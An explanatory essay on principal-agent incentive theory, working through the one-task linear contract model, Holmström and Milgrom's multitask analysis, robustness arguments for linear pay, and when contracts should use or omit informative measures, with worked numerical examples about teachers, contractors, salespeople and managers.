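# Paying on many measures or on one: multitask incentive theory and the single proxy

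## What problem do incentive contracts solve?

An incentive contract ties part of a person's pay to an observable result of their work. Sales commissions, piece rates and executive bonuses are all examples. Economists treat them as one problem between a *principal*, who wants work done and pays for it, and an *agent*, who does the work. The principal cannot observe how much effort the agent puts in. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Nobel Prize's lay introduction to the research that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, describes regulating future actions as one important reason to draw up a contract, and gives rewarding good performance as an example.

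Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, illustrate the problem with a salesperson. The company can count the salesperson's orders but cannot see how hard the salesperson works. Orders are a *measure* (or signal), an observable quantity that depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on chance, since a customer may go bankrupt or a rival may cut its prices. If the company wants orders for their own sake, the measure is also the goal. If it wants profit over the next five years but bases pay on this month's orders, then orders are a *proxy*, a measure that predicts the outcome the principal cares about but is not that outcome.

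A salesperson on a fixed salary bears the whole burden of extra effort and gets none of the return. Economists call this moral hazard. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) explain that it arises when both the parties' interests diverge and the principal (here, the employer) cannot see the effort. The obvious remedy is a commission, which ties pay to a measure such as sales. The *pay rate* is the amount pay rises when the measure rises by one unit, and a higher pay rate gives the salesperson more reason to work.

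Pay that depends on results also exposes the salesperson to luck. Most people are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain 1,000 to an even chance of 0 or 2,000. If someone would take the gamble only when its average payout rose to 1,150, the extra 150 is their *risk premium*. The salesperson can work elsewhere, so a company that offers risky pay has to add this premium and therefore bears the cost of the risk. Tying pay more closely to results increases effort but also requires a larger risk premium.

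### The model with one task

The standard model puts numbers on that trade-off. The agent chooses a level of effort *a*, and output is

output = *a* + ε,

where ε is random noise, normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The units are such that one unit of effort is worth one unit of money to the principal. Effort costs the agent *ca*²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is *ca*: the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, each further bit costs more, and *c* sets how fast the cost climbs. Pay is linear in output,

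pay = *s* + *b* × output,

with a fixed sum *s* and a pay rate *b*. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, use this model as a benchmark for numerical methods, because it has an exact solution to check the computer against.

The risk premium comes from an assumption about the agent's taste for risk. Suppose the agent's utility from an amount of money *w* is −e^(−*rw*), where *r* measures risk aversion. If *w* is normally distributed with mean μ and variance *v*, the agent's expected utility works out to be the same as from a certain payment of μ − *rv*/2. The premium is therefore *r*/2 times the variance of pay. Only the part *b*ε of pay is random, and its variance is *b*²σ², so

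risk premium = *rb*²σ²/2.

The principal chooses *s* and *b* while anticipating how the agent will respond, and it is easiest to work backwards from that response. The agent weighs expected pay against the cost of effort and the burden of risk:

*s* + *ba* − *ca*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2.

Neither the fixed sum nor the risk term depends on effort *a*, so the agent raises effort until its marginal cost *ca* equals its marginal reward *b*, which gives *a* = *b*/*c*.

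The fixed sum has a different job. The principal sets *s* just high enough that the agent accepts the contract over the best alternative, which means that expected pay has to cover the cost of effort, the risk premium and whatever the agent could get elsewhere. The principal keeps the rest. Leaving aside the outside option, which is a constant, the principal's expected profit is the joint surplus of the two parties:

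surplus = *a* − *ca*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2.

Substituting *a* = *b*/*c* leaves an expression in *b* alone:

surplus = *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2.

The slope of this expression with respect to *b* is 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ². Setting it to zero and multiplying through by *c* gives 1 − *b* − *rcb*σ² = 0, and hence

*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

Holmström (2016) derives the same formula for a general cost function in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. If the agent is risk-averse and output is noisy, the best commission rate *b* always lies between zero and one. Adding a small commission to a fixed salary raises output roughly in proportion to *b*, while the risk premium grows only with *b*², so a little incentive is always worth having. Near *b* = 1, the agent's effort is already close to ideal, so a small cut in the rate loses almost nothing and substantially reduces the risk premium.

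With *r* = *c* = σ² = 1, the formula gives a pay rate of 0.5. If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for *a* = 1, pay a fixed wage for it, and create a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With hidden effort the agent works half as hard, *a* = 0.5. Output worth 0.5 then costs 0.125 in effort and 0.125 in risk premium, and the surplus is 0.25. Half of the lost 0.25 is work that the agent no longer does, and the other half is the risk premium. Other pay rates do worse:

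| Pay rate | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, effort is at its ideal level but the surplus is zero, because the risk premium cancels the whole gain from the extra work.

The best rate is lower when output is noisier, the agent is more risk-averse or the cost of effort is steeper. Doubling σ² to 2 lowers the rate to 1/3 and the surplus to 1/6. The steepness of the cost curve, *c*, matters because *a* = *b*/*c*. When *c* is high, the agent hardly responds to a higher rate, so the principal gets little effort in exchange for the added risk. If *r* or σ² is zero, the best rate is 1. The agent then keeps every unit of extra output and pays the principal a fixed fee, like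 a taxi driver who rents the cab and keeps the fares.

### Why economists assume linear pay

Nothing so far explains why pay should be linear in output. The principal could instead offer a bonus for passing a target, or a fixed wage with a penalty for terrible results, and in the model as stated the penalty works very well. Holmström recounts the argument, due to the economist James Mirrlees. Under normally distributed noise, very bad results are strong evidence of low effort. With σ² = 1, an output of −3 is about 33 times as likely from an agent who exerts no effort as from one who exerts *a* = 1, and the ratio grows without limit as output falls. By continuing to lower the threshold for the penalty and make the penalty harsher, the principal can get as close as she likes to the surplus of 0.5 that she would reach if she could see effort. This requires that the agent's utility have no lower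 bound, which is true of the utility function above.

Nobody writes contracts like that, and Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. But he did not want to assume linear pay merely because it is simple and common, so he looked for what was missing from the model. He and Paul Milgrom concluded that it was time. A real salesperson can adjust their effort as sales come in. Someone who needs a certain monthly total to earn a bonus, and is far short of it in the last week, may as well push sales into next month to get a head start on the next target. Someone who has already passed the target has the same reason to delay. Under a commission, the next sale earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales, so delay gains nothing.

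Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this into a theorem. In the simplest version, the agent sells one unit or none in each period and chooses effort knowing all past sales. Under exponential utility, earlier gains or losses do not change the agent's attitude to the next gamble. If the cost of effort is also a money cost, every period therefore presents the same problem and has the same solution, a base payment plus a bonus per sale. Adding up the periods gives total pay that is linear in total sales. In continuous time, the agent controls the average rate at which a randomly fluctuating total grows. The best contract is then the same as if the agent chose the mean of a normal distribution once and the principal could offer only linear pay, which is the one-task model above. The theorem also covers several totals,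 with a separate pay rate on each.

Holmström and Milgrom attribute the theorem partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which would let the agent exploit any complicated rule. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, thinks it actually holds because the problem looks the same at every moment. If Carroll is right, the theorem is more fragile than the salesperson story suggests, because it would fail if the agent's appetite for risk changed with income.

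Carroll offers a different argument, in which the principal does not know everything the agent could do. Suppose a linear contract gives the agent one third of output, and the principal knows of one action that would give him an expected payoff of 400. The agent may have other options she doesn't know about, but he will choose one only if it is worth at least 400 to him. She keeps two thirds of output, twice what she pays him, so she is guaranteed at least 800 on average. Other contracts also guarantee her something, but Carroll proved that none guarantees more than the best linear one.

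Later results assume that the principal knows the average output of each action but not how output varies around it. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen showed that a linear contract then maximizes her worst-case payoff. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extended this to an agent with any number of tasks and a measure for each. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the averages, so the agent's choice and the principal's payoff are the same under every distribution that fits them. For any other contract, Zuo constructs a distribution with the known averages under which some linear contract does at least as well. That linear contract does equally well under every other such distribution, so its worst case is at least as good as the other contract's.

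These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Carroll and Zuo both assume a risk-neutral agent with *limited liability*, meaning that pay can never fall below a fixed minimum. Their models have no risk premium, and so lack the trade-off that produced the rate of 0.5. The rate also changes when the principal guards against actions she does not know about. Suppose she knows of one productive action, with expected output of 100 and a cost to the agent of 25. Carroll's formula sets the agent's share at the square root of 25/100, or one half, which guarantees her 25. If she were certain that the only alternative was idling, a share of one quarter would be enough to get the work done, and she would keep 75. For this reason, Carroll warns against using his theorem to justify the common practice of assuming a fully known environment and then considering only linear contracts. The one-task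 model follows that practice, and its justification is the 1987 theorem.

The robustness argument is also not settled in every detail. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that a principal in Carroll's setting can improve her worst-case guarantee by drawing the contract at random, though every contract in the draw can still be linear. They also list several recent models in which the contract with the best guarantee is not linear.

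### What a straight line leaves out

A principal who does know the details can earn much less from a commission than from the best contract. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, idling produces an output of 1 at no cost to the agent, and working produces 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing otherwise, the agent works and the principal keeps 5/3. A commission must be at least two thirds for the agent's share of the two extra units to cover the cost of working. But it applies to all three units, so the principal keeps only 1, the same as if she paid nothing and let the agent idle. With *n* possible actions, the best contract can earn up to *n* times as much as the best commission.

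The best contract can also be very odd. In another of their examples, payment rises to 3.93 when output is 5, drops to 2.04 at 5.1 and is zero at 5.2. A salesperson on such a contract would hide or cancel orders, which is some reason to prefer a linear contract.

The one-task model avoids the loss in the example of idling and working because its fixed sum *s* can be negative, so the agent in effect pays for the first units. Total pay can therefore be negative too. In the worked example, where the outside option is worth zero, the fixed sum is zero and the agent earns half of output. Output falls below zero about 31% of the time, and the agent then owes the principal money, which few employment contracts allow. The exact rate of 0.5 is less reliable than the direction in which it moves when noise or risk aversion changes.

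A more serious omission is that the agent in this model has only one task, so effort can vary only in amount. A real salesperson also looks after existing customers and decides whether to talk someone into a product they do not need. The company can count orders almost perfectly, can learn something about customers' goodwill from surveys, and may have no measure of the rest. A commission on orders then affects how the salesperson divides effort among these tasks as well as the total amount of effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked which of the available measures should determine pay when a job has several parts.

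## What changes when the agent has several tasks?

When Holmström and Milgrom published their 1991 paper, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents thought a fixed wage would do less harm, because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests cover. The one-task model can't support the opponents' view, because in that model a small commission is always better than a fixed wage. With several tasks, either side can be right, depending mainly on how much harder or easier work on one task makes work on another.

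### The model

The agent now chooses a list of efforts, *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), one for each task. The whole list costs the agent *C*(*a*) and brings the principal a benefit *B*(*a*). In the simplest version each task has its own measure,

measure *i* = *a*ᵢ + εᵢ,

and a task that nobody can measure is one whose noise has infinite variance. Holmström and Milgrom also allow measures that respond to several kinds of effort at once, and jobs with fewer measures than tasks. Pay is still linear, with a fixed sum *s* and a separate pay rate *b*ᵢ on each measure.

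The agent's *certainty equivalent* is the certain payment that he would value as highly as the contract, after subtracting his cost of effort. It has the same three parts as before, expected pay less the cost of effort less the risk premium:

*s* + *b*₁*a*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*a*ₙ − *C*(*a*) − *rb*ᵀΣ*b*/2.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with the variances σᵢ² on its diagonal and the covariances between measures everywhere else. The variance of total pay is *b*ᵀΣ*b*, which equals *b*₁²σ₁² + … + *b*ₙ²σₙ² if the noise is independent across measures. As before, the principal chooses the pay rates to maximize the joint surplus *B*(*a*) − *C*(*a*) − *rb*ᵀΣ*b*/2.

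The agent raises effort on each task until the task's marginal cost *C*ᵢ equals its pay rate *b*ᵢ. Effort on one task can also change the marginal cost of another. *C*ᵢⱼ is the amount by which one more unit of effort on task *j* raises the marginal cost of task *i*. When *i* and *j* are the same task, this is the slope *c* from the one-task model. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, and an hour on one makes the next hour on the other more tiring. If *C*₁₂ is negative, they are *complements*, and work on one makes the other easier.

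Suppose there are two tasks with independent noise, and the principal wants one more unit of effort on task 1 without any change in task 2. The extra effort raises the agent's marginal costs by *C*₁₁ and *C*₁₂, so she has to raise the two pay rates by the same amounts. Each unit added to a rate *b*ᵢ adds *r*σᵢ²*b*ᵢ to the risk premium. In return she gets a benefit *B*₁, from which she must subtract the agent's marginal cost, *b*₁. At the best contract the gain just covers the extra risk:

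*B*₁ − *b*₁ = *r*(*C*₁₁σ₁²*b*₁ + *C*₁₂σ₂²*b*₂).

Task 2 has an equation of the same form. For any number of tasks, the equations together are *B*′ − *b* = *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σ*b*, and solving for the pay rates gives Holmström and Milgrom's rule:

*b* = (*I* + *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹*B*′.

*B*′ is the list of marginal benefits (*B*₁, …, *B*ₙ), [*C*ᵢⱼ] is the table of cost interactions, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The superscript −1 denotes a matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing. The rule holds only when the agent puts some effort into every task. With a single task and *B*₁ = 1, it reduces to *b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

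The interactions in the rule come from the agent's costs. A school may value two skills more together than apart, but that affects the rule only through the marginal benefits in *B*′.

### Independent tasks

If every *C*ᵢⱼ between different tasks is zero and the noise terms are independent, the rule splits into *n* separate formulas:

*b*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ/(1 + *rC*ᵢᵢσᵢ²).

If two tasks have *B*ᵢ = *C*ᵢᵢ = *r* = 1 and noise variances of 1 and 4, the best rates are 0.5 and 0.2, the same as if each task were the agent's only one. The total surplus is the sum of the surpluses from the two tasks, 0.25 and 0.10. Paying on the noisier measure doesn't reduce the surplus from the other task, so a principal with twenty such tasks would pay on all twenty measures.

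So having many measures is not in itself a reason to use a *sparse contract*, which sets a pay rate of zero on most of them.

### A teacher with one test

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, *a*₁, and higher-order thinking, *a*₂. A test measures basic skills with some noise, and nothing measures thinking. The school can set only *b*₁, but the teacher will adjust both efforts in response.

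If the tasks are substitutes, one more unit of effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking by *C*₁₂. Teaching thinking earns nothing, so the teacher cuts back on it until its marginal cost has fallen to zero again, which takes *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units. The school gains *B*₁ and loses *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The cutback also frees some of the teacher's energy, so the marginal cost of basic skills climbs by only *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂ per unit. Putting this net benefit and this flatter cost into the one-task formula gives

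*b*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)/(1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

If *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *r*σ² all equal 1, only the interaction, *C*₁₂, varies. The best rate is 0.50 when *C*₁₂ is 0, as in the one-task model. It falls to 0.29 when *C*₁₂ is 0.5 and to 0.08 when it is 0.9. The accuracy of the test and the value of basic skills are the same in all three cases.

If the tasks are complements, the best rate rises instead. For example, a teacher who has explained why a method works may find it easier to drill students in using it. At *C*₁₂ = −0.5 the best rate is 0.86, and at −0.7 it is 1.13, more than basic skills are worth to the school. The school pays extra because paying on the test is its only way to reward the teaching of thinking.

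The formula for substitutes assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without pay for it, an assumption that one-task models can ignore. If they did none, a bonus on test scores would have nothing to draw effort away from, and the best rate would be 0.50 even with *C*₁₂ at 0.9. Holmström and Milgrom defend the assumption by arguing that people do not dislike small amounts of work. They may enjoy a job up to some point and need incentives only beyond it.

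To see what that implies, suppose the marginal cost of each kind of teaching starts at −1, so that the teacher enjoys the first part of it, and let *C*₁₂ = 0.5. The cost of effort is then (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2 + *a*₁*a*₂/2 − *a*₁ − *a*₂, and different pay rates on the test have these effects:

| Pay rate on the test | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
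| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

A school that used the one-task rate of 0.50 would get less than half the possible gain from incentive pay. Any rate above about 0.57 would leave it worse off than a fixed wage. Supporters and opponents of test-based pay who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about a real proposal if they had different rates in mind.

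The best rate can be negative, meaning that the school would dock a teacher's pay for good scores. With *C*₁₂ = 0.5, this happens when basic skills are worth less than half as much as thinking. But a teacher can usually lower students' scores without any effort, and a negative rate would then reward the teacher for doing so. In that case, the school does best to pay nothing for test scores. This can happen even when the test has no noise.

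### A better measure of the other task

Suppose the school starts to grade essays as a measure of thinking. If essay grades are as reliable as the test, with a variance of 1, the general rule gives a rate of 0.40 on each. If their variance is 4, the rates are 0.33 on the test and 0.17 on the essays. Without essay grades, the rate on the test was 0.29. The school can pay more on the same test as essay grades become more reliable, because pay on the essays keeps the teacher's attention on thinking as well.

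Holmström sums this up as two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. The principal can pay for that work on whatever poor measure exists, or she can pay less for the tasks that compete with it. The second method works even when the work has no measure at all. If a competing task is measured perfectly and paid at its full value, lowering its rate slightly loses almost nothing on that task, as in the one-task model, while the agent puts more effort into the neglected one.

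### Why a home renovation contract may have no deadline bonus

Substitution is strongest when the tasks compete for the same hours. The agent's cost then depends only on total effort, *a*₁ + *a*₂, and he will do some of both only if both pay the same rate. If one task has no measure, its rate is zero, so the other rate must also be zero for him to do both.

Holmström and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. Builders often finish late, the delays can badly disrupt a household, and a completion date is easy to check. Yet home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though commercial construction contracts commonly do. In the model, the contractor is willing to work some number of hours for a fixed fee. He divides his hours between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which she cannot. Both kinds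 of work are valuable to her, but a job with none of the unmeasured kind is worth nothing.

Under these assumptions the best linear contract is a fixed fee. The proof compares it with the alternatives:

- With no bonus, the contractor works the hours he is willing to work and doesn't care how he divides them. He may as well follow the homeowner's wishes, so she gets the best possible division of those hours.
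- With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour on timely completion earns more than an hour on anything else and costs the contractor the same. He moves every hour there, and the job becomes worthless.
- With a penalty for speed, he puts no effort into finishing on time and works no more hours than before. The homeowner gets less than she would from the same hours well divided.

The argument does not depend on risk, which only adds to the cost of bonuses and penalties. The result therefore holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk or the homeowner can observe the completion date perfectly. In the one-task model, either condition would make the best pay rate 1.

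The result depends on extreme assumptions. A tiny bonus ruins the job only because the contractor is exactly indifferent about where the hours go. If he takes some pride in careful work, or gets tired of doing one thing all day, a small bonus will shift only a few hours, as it does in the table for the teacher. The best bonus is then small but need not be zero. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void a deadline clause. Their own explanation has the advantage of covering the commercial case, where buildings are more standardized and buyers can specify and check quality. It also fits manufacturing, where piece rates are fairly rare and firms that use them often inspect quality carefully.

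### Owning the equipment

A fixed wage protects the unmeasured work but forgoes the extra effort that incentives could have produced. Holmström and Milgrom then consider what else a principal can change, starting with who owns the equipment.

A delivery company can count a driver's deliveries but cannot tell how well he looks after the van. If the company owns the van, paying per delivery would make him neglect it, so the company pays a fixed wage, as with the home contractor. If the driver owns the van, he bears any loss in its value and so has a strong reason to look after it. Under a fixed fee, he would spend too much time on maintenance and too little on deliveries, so the company has to pay well for each delivery to balance the two.

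Ownership therefore goes together with strong incentives, and employment with weak ones. But ownership exposes the driver to risk from both noise in the delivery count and swings in the value of the van. If there were no noise, an owner-driver with a pay rate of 1 would divide his time ideally. As noise or risk aversion grows, the owner-driver arrangement gets worse while the employee's fixed wage is unaffected, so employment eventually becomes better.

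At the time, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder. Managers of company-owned restaurants, which were otherwise very similar, typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the model, incentives jump rather than rise gradually between the two arrangements because a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value. But the chains did not assign managers and franchisees to restaurants at random, so the comparison cannot rule out other reasons for the difference.

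### The sales-force evidence

The evidence that Holmström and Milgrom examine most closely comes from the American electronic components industry, where manufacturers sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), in *Integration of the Sales Force*, asked what predicted the choice. Erin Anderson's follow-up, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), used data from 13 manufacturers covering 159 sales districts. Its main finding was that firms were more likely to use employees where a salesperson's performance was harder to evaluate. Employees were also more common in districts that needed a lot of work other than selling, while company size made no difference.

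Both patterns fit the model if part of a salesperson's job is to build goodwill that nobody can measure. An independent representative keeps the benefit of loyal customers, as the driver keeps the van, and so needs a high commission to make current sales equally attractive. When the firm can't tell who made a sale, perhaps because several people worked on it, a high commission mostly adds risk, and a salaried employee becomes the better choice. An independent representative who gains nothing from work such as promoting a new product will not do it.

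The studies were designed to test transaction cost economics, not this model. In that theory, firms bring work in-house mainly when it requires investments that would lose their value outside the relationship. Holmström and Milgrom report that most variables from the theory, such as specialized training, had no significant effect. But Anderson and Schmittlein found that the use of employees also rose with the importance of such investments, and Anderson concluded that the 1985 data generally supported the theory. Both studies found a link between poor measurement and the use of employees, but it is a correlation within one industry, and both theories predict it.

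Another objection is that many independent representatives are sizeable firms, which should not be very averse to risk. Holmström and Milgrom answer that strong incentives must be costly for the model to work, but the cost need not come from risk aversion. Strong incentives would also be costly if the measure rewarded the wrong actions, as in the economist George Baker's distortion model.

### Forbidding other work

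According to Holmström, the independent representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while the employees had fixed wages and could not. He and Milgrom explain this link between pay and freedom with a model in which the agent has one task for the principal and several private activities, such as personal phone calls or a business on the side. The principal can forbid or allow each activity, but she can't limit the time the agent spends on it.

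If an hour of the agent's work is worth *B* to the principal and earns the agent *b*, he continues a private activity until another hour of it is worth only *b* to him. If the principal forbids the activity, his total hours do not change, and all the time he spent on it goes to her task. She should therefore allow it only if those hours are worth more to him, on average, than *B*. His enjoyment matters to her because an agent with more freedom will accept a lower salary.

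Suppose that *B* = 1 and that *t* hours of a private activity are worth 1.4*t* − *t*²/2 to the agent. At a pay rate of 0.5, he spends 0.9 hours on it. Those hours are worth about 0.86 to him, but would have been worth 0.90 to the principal if he had worked instead. She should forbid the activity because his weak incentives lead him to overdo it. At a pay rate of 0.8, he spends only 0.6 hours on it, which are worth 0.66 to him and would have been worth 0.60 to her, so she should allow it.

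More generally, the lower the pay rate, the more private activities the principal should forbid. Poor measurement lowers the pay rate, so it also leads to stricter rules. Holmström and Milgrom see the rigidity of bureaucracies partly as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. The model also predicts that people who work from home, where private activities are hard to forbid, will have a larger share of their pay tied to results. Awkwardly for fairness, it implies that the principal may forbid the more valuable of two activities because the agent would be tempted to spend too long on it.

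This gives a second explanation for why some firms employ their own sales forces. If a firm can stop employees from selling rivals' products more easily than it can stop outside representatives, it will prefer employees when it cannot measure sales well enough to pay a high commission.

### Dividing tasks between two people

Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Suppose a firm needs both output, which it can measure perfectly, and quality, which it cannot measure. Each of its two workers will supply 1 unit of attention for a fixed wage and 2 units at the full pay rate. If each worker is responsible for both tasks, any payment for output destroys quality, so the firm pays both a fixed wage. It receives 2 units of attention and can put 1 into each task. If it instead gives one worker all the output work at the full rate and the other all the quality work at a fixed wage, it receives 2 units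 for output and still has 1 for quality.

Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version for two identical agents and many small tasks, each with its own measure and independent noise. They first show that the agents should never share responsibility for a task. If they do share some tasks, the principal can instead assign each of these entirely to one agent, dividing them so that each task gets as much attention as before and each agent works as much as before. She then no longer needs to pay either agent on the tasks he has given up, which lowers their risk. This is because even a small part in a task exposes an agent to its noise, which amounts to a fixed cost of incentives.

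Holmström and Milgrom show that a principal dividing tasks between two identical agents should give all the hardest-to-measure tasks to one and all the easily measured tasks to the other. The first agent should have weaker incentives and work less intensively than the second. The tasks are grouped this way because an agent who can move attention freely must earn the same effective rate on every task in the job, so a single noisy task makes a high rate expensive for the whole job. If the workloads start out equal, the principal can always do better by moving a little work from the agent with the noisy tasks to the other, because she can then lower the rate on the noisier measures and has to raise it only on the more precise ones.

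Schools could use the same idea. Holmström notes that the economist Derek Neal has proposed giving more of the responsibility for soft skills to specialist teachers, whose pay would not depend on narrow test results.

Many jobs are harder to divide, however. Speed and care in assembling a machine are two aspects of the same movements, so an employer cannot assign them to different people. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to group tasks and "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, which would be a reason to keep them together. If some tasks are large, the benefit of equal workloads may outweigh the benefit of grouping tasks by how easily they can be measured. And if the noise in two measures moves together because both depend on the same market, it is better to give those tasks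 to different people. Each person then bears less risk, and the principal can compare the two results to filter out some of the luck.

### Hiring someone who leans the other way

Some jobs consist of a single decision about how to divide resources. A chief executive who splits a budget between profit and environmental goals cannot give half of that decision to someone else. In such cases, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) propose in *Misaligned Agents* that the firm should choose a manager whose own preferences favour the goal that is harder to measure.

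In their model, the manager learns things the firm does not know before she divides the budget, including how much a unit of money will advance each goal and how much it will raise the measured result. Incentive pay encourages her to use this knowledge, but also to put money where it will improve the measure without improving the outcome. The firm therefore pays more on the goal with the better measure, and the manager puts too much of the budget there. Raising her pay on the badly measured goal would correct the balance but would also waste more money. If she personally prefers that goal, the firm can correct the balance without raising that pay.

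The manager has a preferred share of the budget for goal 1, and so does the firm. Each bears a cost that rises with the square of the distance between the actual share and the preferred one, with slope *c* for the manager and *k* for the firm. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between real and measured productivity for the two goals, so that 1 is a perfect guide and 0 is useless. If all the variances are 1, Chaigneau and Sahuguet's formula has the firm look for a manager whose preferred share for goal 1 is below its own by

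(ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3*c* + *k*).

Suppose *c* = *k* = 1, the correlations are 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for the environment, and the firm wants an even split. If the manager wants the same split, their formulas give pay rates of 0.35 on profit and 0.25 on the environment, and on average 60% of the budget goes to profit. The best manager for this firm would personally give profit only 35%. Her pay rates are 0.375 and 0.225, and the average split is exactly even because her bias toward the environment offsets her pay's bias toward profit.

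The benefit of choosing a biased manager is modest in this example. The joint surplus is 1 without incentive pay and with a manager who shares the firm's preferences. The best incentive pay raises it to 1.195, and also choosing the biased manager raises it to 1.2025, which adds about 4% to the gain from incentive pay. There is no benefit, and the firm does best with a manager who shares its preferences, if the manager has no useful private knowledge, if both measures are worthless, or if both are perfect.

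In an earlier draft, Chaigneau and Sahuguet illustrate the idea with a product manager who can improve either quality or cost. If cost is easier to measure, the firm should hire someone who cares about quality more than the firm does and then pay her for cutting costs. Her own preferences protect quality, so the firm can keep her pay for cutting costs high, whereas the school protected the teacher's unmeasured task by paying less on the test.

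Some firms promise to protect the environment but tie almost none of their executives' pay to it. Critics have called this window dressing, but Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the theory to argue that a firm might sensibly hire an executive who already cares about the environment and pay her for financial results. They support this with examples rather than a test. A firm that was only pretending to care would also leave environmental results out of its pay contracts, so we can't tell from the contracts alone which explanation is right. Comparing executives would be a better test, since the model predicts that those with the strongest environmental commitments have the weakest pay incentives for environmental results.

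In the basic model the firm can also pick a manager with exactly the preferences it wants, which is harder in practice. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that hospitals hire doctors who like to spend time with patients and then pay them for short-term outcomes, but they add that such pay may attract doctors who prefer the procedures that improve those outcomes. The hospital would need to tell the two kinds of doctor apart before hiring them.

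## When should a contract leave an informative measure out?

Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral hazard and observability* that a measure that adds any information about the agent's effort, however noisy, can make both the principal and the agent better off if the principal can obtain it and write it into the contract for free. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. Taken at face value, it means that a contract should use every relevant measure, and that a principal who pays on only a few of them wastes information.

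### Why even a noisy measure helps

Suppose that the agent either works or shirks. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the probability of a result *x* if he works and *p*₀(*x*) its probability if he shirks. Holmström shows in his prize lecture that the best contract sets pay *w* for each result so that

1/*u*′(*w*) = λ + μ(1 − *p*₀(*x*)/*p*₁(*x*)).

Here *u*′(*w*) is the agent's marginal utility of money, which falls as he gets richer, so the left side rises with pay. λ and μ are positive constants that depend on how hard it is to get him to accept the job and to work. The result affects pay only through the ratio *p*₀/*p*₁. Pay is higher for results that are more typical of an agent who works than of one who shirks.

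With a second measure *y*, the formula is the same except that the ratio becomes *p*₀(*x*, *y*)/*p*₁(*x*, *y*). If this ratio changes with *y* when *x* stays the same, pay should change with *y*. If it doesn't, *y* adds no information about effort beyond what *x* provides, and the principal should ignore it. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss, the size of the loss provides no further information about the precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss.

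The principle holds even for a noisy measure, because the principal can give it a very small weight. For any given *x*, a small weight on *y* improves incentives in proportion to the weight, while the extra risk premium grows only with the square of the weight.

A measure can be useful even if effort doesn't affect it. Suppose a salesperson's luck has a correlation of 0.8 with orders across the industry. In the one-task model with *r* = *c* = σ² = 1, adjusting the salesperson's orders for industry orders removes 64% of the variance and raises the best pay rate from 0.50 to 0.74. The 1979 paper has a similar example about a repairman who maintains some of a machine's parts, though the others can also fail. He should get less if one of his parts fails than if another part fails after the same running time. In the worked solution, the difference is equivalent to one average lifetime of the parts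 he maintains.

These calculations assume that the agent has no other tasks. In his lecture, Holmström warns that paying colleagues according to their relative performance can discourage cooperation or encourage collusion. He also advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because their investment decisions should take oil prices into account.

The 1979 theorem has limits, several of which Holmström pointed out at the time. It does not establish how valuable a measure is. It also may not hold if the principal can use only certain kinds of contract, such as linear ones. Suppose she learns whether the market was unusually volatile this month. She would like to put less weight on sales in a volatile month, but a linear contract can only add or subtract an amount for volatility. If volatility is unrelated to effort and to whether luck was good or bad, the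 best linear contract ignores it.

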